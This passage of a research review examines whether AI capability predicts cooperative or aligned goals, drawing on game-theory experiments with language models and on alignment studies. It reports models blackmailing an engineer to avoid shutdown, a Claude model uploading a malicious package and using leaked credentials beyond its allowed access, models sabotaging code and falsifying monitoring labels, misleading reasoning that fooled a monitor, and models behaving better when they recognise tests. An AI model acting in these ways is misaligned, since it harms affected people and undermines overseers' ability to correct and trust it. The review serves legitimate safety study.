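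GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with related models that reason before they answer. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated in single-round games.

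| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In standard game theory, a player who wants only points and will never meet the others again should defect. The prompts did not give the models a goal, but most of the reasoning models acted like such a player. Claude also reasoned but did not act this way, so reasoning alone doesn't explain why the others defected. Their training presumably also affected which considerations they gave weight to.

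The researchers then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned about five times as much as groups of o1, which cooperated only about 20 percent of the time. In groups with two of each, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Cooperation in these mixed groups fell from about 58 percent to below 50. However, the researchers did not tell the models in advance that there would be more rounds, so the models had less reason to think about the future than the people in the experiments by Proto and colleagues.

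Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer public goods game that let players enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

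| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the original experiment contributed about 18.3 tokens. The ordinary models all contributed more on average than the reasoning models. o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff.

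But o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, which complicates the claim in the paper's title. The high-reasoning result comes from a single run, in which contributions varied widely. Players in that run earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. More reasoning may therefore have made o3-mini contribute more without making its groups better at cooperating.

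In these two studies, the groups of more advanced reasoning models defected more, which is close to the result requested in the essay on attractor basins. But the models are now old, and the results of later experiments are more mixed.

### How long the game will last

In the steel game, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the same payoffs in tournaments where each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round. These chances correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so selfish players have reason to cooperate in the first two cases but not in the last.

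The researchers began each of these tournaments with two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, including Tit for Tat. After each of the first four phases, successful players received more copies and unsuccessful ones fewer. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
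| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When matches were likely to be short, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16 in a population of 24, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. In the longer matches, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated less than its successor, at 63 percent when the chance of ending was 10 percent and 47 percent when it was 25 percent. The newer Gemini thus cooperated more when cooperation improved its score, much as the high-scoring people did, and almost stopped cooperating when it didn't.

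The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, and Gemini's behaviour suited that instruction better than GPT-4o mini's did. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages and population sizes may partly reflect chance, but the contrast in the short matches is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested newer reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous opponents and only 18 percent with extortioners. All three cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time overall, close to the 57 percent for the older Claude 3.5 but above the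 43 percent for GPT-4o.

The models' refusal to cooperate with extortioners is striking, because a player who only wants points usually scores higher by giving in if the game is long enough. Refusing could raise the player's score if it made the opponent change its strategy, but these opponents followed a fixed script.

de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a player more points whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated in this game only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match an uncooperative opponent. The newer ones always cooperated. This is a clear case of greater competence producing more cooperation, but the newer models did not have to care about the other player to choose it.

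### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated or competed in auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

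Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models from the same developer tended to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its four larger models about 70 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

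These differences between small and large models may partly reflect which opponents they played. Affonso had 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, play one another as well as fixed strategies. The nine frontier models faced only fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model that responds to its opponent will cooperate more often against more cooperative opponents. But this cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because the model cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated.

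Successive models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on cooperation, which should not have happened if greater capability pushed all models towards it. Affonso's findings therefore fit the predictive version of the orthogonality thesis, according to which capability and goals will show little or no link in real systems. But they fit it only to the extent that cooperation in these games reflects a model's goals.

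Language models also don't behave like people of varying intelligence. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), people in prisoner's dilemma studies cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time, but every model tested either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. In public goods games, people typically contribute less as the game goes on. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less.

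Small changes to the prompt can alter the results too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number affected cooperation in all five models it analysed, and in different ways. This scaling should make no difference to a player who maximises expected utility. If every payoff in the steel game were multiplied by 100, the required discount factor would be (500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still 0.5.

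The number of earlier rounds shown to a model can have an even stranger effect on how often it cooperates. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 percent of the time when shown no earlier rounds, 0.2 percent when shown one, 99 percent when shown three, and 0 percent when shown five. Llama 3.3, by contrast, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how many rounds it was shown. A single cooperation rate may therefore depend as much on the wording and layout of an experiment as on the model.

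### Sharing a resource with a king

Nearly all of these games give the players equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests what happens when one player has more. The experiment follows a study by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played in groups of four. In that study, groups cooperated less when one member had more power than the rest.

In Borah's version, four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking it. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. A player's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

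Some groups have a boss, who moves last and sees what the others took but can take no more than they can. Others have a king, who also moves last but can take everything that is left. A third kind of group has a king who can lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
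| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell had only five runs, so the intermediate percentages are imprecise. Still, models that shared perfectly as equals often destroyed the pool when one of them had much more power. Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 73 percent with a king and by 87 percent with a king who could lie. Greater capability did not reliably prevent this, since GPT-4o's groups survived under a king and GPT-5's did not.

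The collapse was not in the king's interest either. Suppose the three other players take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it gets 25 once and nothing afterwards. A king who takes only $15 gets 5 + 15 = 20 each round, or 240 over 12 rounds. A selfish king does best by taking only $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last. In the surviving runs that Borah examined in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings behaved roughly like this.

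GPT-5's groups earned an average of 185 in total under a king, compared with 925 as equals. Even a king who received all 185 would have earned less than the average equal, who got about 231. So these kings did not act in their own long-term interest. In separate tests, the models chose the better long-term plan at least 92 percent of the time, which suggests that they could recognise it but did not apply it during the game.

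A more capable king might well preserve the pool, but it would have no selfish reason to share the proceeds fairly, as in Thompson's account of a superintelligence that taxes its subjects. The experiment is evidence that cooperation among equals does not carry over to unequal players, but it is not evidence that greater intelligence makes rulers more destructive.

Scarcity can also undermine cooperation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents shared a fishery and could write their own rules. When fish were plentiful, being able to write rules raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. It gave no such advantage when the fishery could not feed all five, though extended reasoning partly helped. The agents' decisions also depended on how they saw the sacrifice. They approved the same removal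 of a member 8 percent of the time when they could see in advance who would go, and 55 percent when the removal was deferred.

### When helping costs nothing

Selfishness cannot explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied cooperation without any conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other copies held. A copy could send information without penalty and still keep it, and all ten were instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue.

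Groups of o3 completed only 17 percent as many tasks as perfect players would have. Groups of o3-mini, a less capable model than o3, completed 50 percent, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent. Across the eight models tested, general capability had almost no correlation with performance.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could ask for what it needed and complete its tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. This suggests that the copies of o3 were withholding information from each other.

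However, the models may have handled a large number of automatic requests differently from requests made by other models, in which case the test doesn't measure only their willingness to help. Copies of o3-mini answered about 95 percent of the requests they received from each other, but when software made the requests, the group's performance fell from 50 to 17 percent.

A small bonus for sharing information improved the performance of models that had withheld it. Some of these models may have pursued their own revenue despite instructions to maximise everyone's. If so, they failed to adopt the goal the researchers had given them, and greater capability did not fix this.

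### What the last round reveals about goals

In all these experiments, researchers set the payoffs and observe behaviour, but they don't observe what a player ultimately wants. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs in the steel game, for example, can cooperate as steadily as two AIs that care about each other.

A one-round game can sometimes distinguish these cases. Suppose an AI values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of its own. If its partner cooperates, it values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so it cooperates only if w is above 2/3. A selfish AI, with w equal to 0, defects. The last round of a repeated game is a similar test if the players know it is the last, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

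Affonso's ten-round games provide such a test. The table shows how often three models cooperated in the last round and how they responded to an opponent's previous move.

| | Last round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round 9 and then always defected. One would expect this from a player who cooperates only for its own benefit. De Melo and colleagues found a similar contrast after 20 rounds with a generous opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice in that round depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expression.

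Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be inclined to act on the fact that defection in the last round can't be punished. A habit of cooperating learned in training would produce the same choices. Defection is also hard to interpret. A model that defects in the last round may be selfish, or it may think the researchers want it to score as many points as possible.

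A model's choice in the last round of an experiment may also affect what happens to it afterward, because developers can read its answers, retrain it, or decide not to release it. A model that understood this could have a selfish reason to cooperate in that round, even if its final goal were to make paperclips.

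## What trained AI models show about goals and capability

Besides watching language models play games, researchers have asked them to choose between hundreds of possible events, retrained them to see what changed, and examined how the models behaved when tests went wrong. The results bear on the predictive version of the orthogonality thesis.

Capability and goals could be linked in two ways. Greater capability might itself push an AI towards certain goals, as many critics of the thesis hope. Or capability and goals might both come from the same source, such as the human writing that language models learn from. In that case, the link would last only as long as developers kept using that source.

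### Preferences that become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the stated preferences of 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question asked which of two events the model would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

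They then looked for a utility function that would predict each model's choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave the utility of each event a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the two means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

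This formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

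More capable models had more similar preferences, even across model families. This finding matters most for the predictive version of the thesis because it shows a regular link between capability and at least the stated values of real systems. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. Students who all learn from one textbook also give more similar answers the better they learn it, and they share the textbook's mistakes.

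Some of the values the researchers found were disturbing. They fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the value that GPT-4o placed on N lives in various countries. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there is worth as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's preferences implied roughly this ratio between Japan and the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. On the other hand, larger models were generally more opposed to AIs gaining power by force.

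Part of the increase in coherence may reflect better test-taking. The results pool both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent between the two events. A model whose answers depend more on the content will seem to have stronger preferences, even if its values are the same.

### What models learn from stories about AI

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. But human writing also contains villains, many of which are machines, so models may absorb bad values too.

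Earlier research at the AI company Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's model Claude did this. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which it did not use software tools. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it would expect an AI in such a story to. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

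The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, but with better answers that often explain the AI's ethical reasons | About 3% |
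| About 85 million tokens of these better answers | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, but without a final revision to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training a model to explain to other people why they shouldn't cheat made it less likely to cheat when it had the chance, even though the AI in the training conversations faced no temptation itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this approach persisted through later training.

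These results show that a model's values in one situation can be closely connected to its values in another, but not that its values are closely connected to its capability. Every row of the table starts from the same model, and a relatively small amount of text was enough to change its behavior.

Good behaviour learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations. Training on scenarios that resembled a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the work of another group at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

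### Changing values without changing abilities

Bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, for instance recommending that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

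In a second version of the experiment, the users asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model almost never became misaligned. In the first version, the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant to be, not just what kind of code to write. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, later found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

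A little extra training can thus make a model helpful or malicious while leaving its knowledge broadly the same. This supports the predictive version of the thesis. But the values did not vary freely in this experiment, because changing one changed many others. The malicious model also expressed familiar opinions, which it could have learned from human writing. A paperclip maximiser's values would be stranger and may be harder to produce by fine-tuning a language model.

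Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to remove bad behaviour without making a model less capable. They had AI agents invent training methods and try each one on a model for about half an hour. The best methods significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving general capability. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The results would be surprising if honesty and capability depended closely on each other. However, Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

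### Do more capable models learn the wrong goal less often?

Thorstad argues that greater capability makes goal misgeneralisation less likely. In this type of failure, an AI learns a goal that leads to good results during training but bad ones elsewhere. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and caused deforestation where there were fewer.

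Thorstad thinks that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. As AIs become more capable and learn from more varied situations, they should misgeneralise less, much as people do. He also argues that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would threaten humanity only if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or far too much about something else.

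To illustrate how well models understand human values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its goal would be to reduce suffering and not to cause needless harm. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

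These answers show that GPT-4o could identify what a decent person would say. It might not act accordingly, like the AI in Dung's example that writes excellent ethics papers but only wants paperclips. Unlike the chest-opening agent, a language model can explain what its designers want, so it will seldom do harm by misunderstanding them, though it may still do harm for other reasons.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

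*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to find a hidden piece of data. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

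Throughout the exercise, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. The researchers showed pieces of this evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. When the researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

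Mythos 5 could therefore recognise a real system and see that its actions might hurt people, but neither ability reliably restrained it. In a milder case described by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation and justified it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI.

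The Mythos 5 incident also complicates the argument that an agent's goal need not distort its beliefs. Pursuing its task seems to have distorted what Mythos 5 believed about its surroundings, or at least what it wrote about them. This fits Taylor's view that real agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. The incident doesn't refute weak orthogonality, since a different AI could pursue the same task without deceiving itself.

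In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks that changes in training probably explain the improvement, and has some evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran the exercise from various points, this model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance rather than because it had better values than Mythos 5.

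The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5 in tests where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The four incidents show that a model can know a good deal about human values and still give them too little weight when they get in the way of a task. They are not examples of AIs with alien final goals, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond completing their tasks. The training experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that developers can make models more likely to act on what they know about human values, but that models don't do so automatically just because they have the knowledge.

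### Models that consider their own training

If AIs protect their goals from change, it matters even more which goals they acquire first. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models want to keep their values by describing futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Suppose a model much prefers x to y and only slightly prefers v to w. If it wants to keep its values, it should dislike a future that reverses the first preference more than one that reverses the second. Larger models showed this pattern more strongly. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean current models actively resist having their values changed.

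Some models also appear to consider how training will affect them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed this while reviewing standard tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for training, and that if it did something bad now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make future models more likely to do the same. The tests had not mentioned training or future models.

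OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered the possibility and went ahead anyway.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting the goals it thought its developers wanted it to have. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them after release. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit of reasoning this way grew out of attempts to work out what would earn a reward.

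The essay on attractor basins cites a 2024 study in which a model defended its values against retraining as support for its optimism about AI. The study may well show that good values can be stable. However, Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity implies that a paperclip maximiser would defend its values too, so such stability is not evidence that intelligence leads to good values.

### When a model recognises a test

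More capable models may also appear to have better values because they are better at noticing when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent in Anthropic's tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical answer. When researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being in a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

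Recognising tests could make capability and good behaviour appear linked when they are not. Suppose that two models would each misbehave in 10 percent of the situations they thought were real, and never in those they recognised as tests. If the weaker model recognises 20 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 10 percent of the remaining 80 percent, which is 8 percent of all tests. If the stronger model recognises 90 percent, it will misbehave in only 1 percent. The stronger model will misbehave one-eighth as often in tests, although the two behave identically in the real world.

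Reading a model's written reasoning can help to detect this, but this method may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, the written reasoning was also misleading. When Anthropic later gave it to an automated monitor designed to catch dangerous behaviour, the monitor concluded from it that the exercise was a simulation.

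### A small sample of possible minds

Even perfect tests of today's models could do little to confirm or refute weak orthogonality. One highly capable AI with an alien goal would show that such minds are possible, but they could still be possible even if every language model tested were well behaved. The 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues studied are also far from independent observations, since they learned from much of the same text. Similarities among them may come from that shared text rather than from a limit on which goals a capable AI can have.

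Some of the strongest chess and Go programs became superhuman by playing only against themselves. They learned without human text and did not need to absorb any human values. Their abilities are narrow, so they don't show that a general intelligence could develop this way. But they suggest that the link between capability and human values in language models may depend on how developers train them.

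The evidence for the predictive version is mixed so far. More capable language models have more similar stated preferences, which counts against it. But developers can change a model's behaviour considerably without much effect on its abilities, and in Affonso's games, which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation.

Future systems may not follow the same pattern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks. If models have similar values because they learn from human writing, their values could become less similar as they learn more from rewards and less from text.
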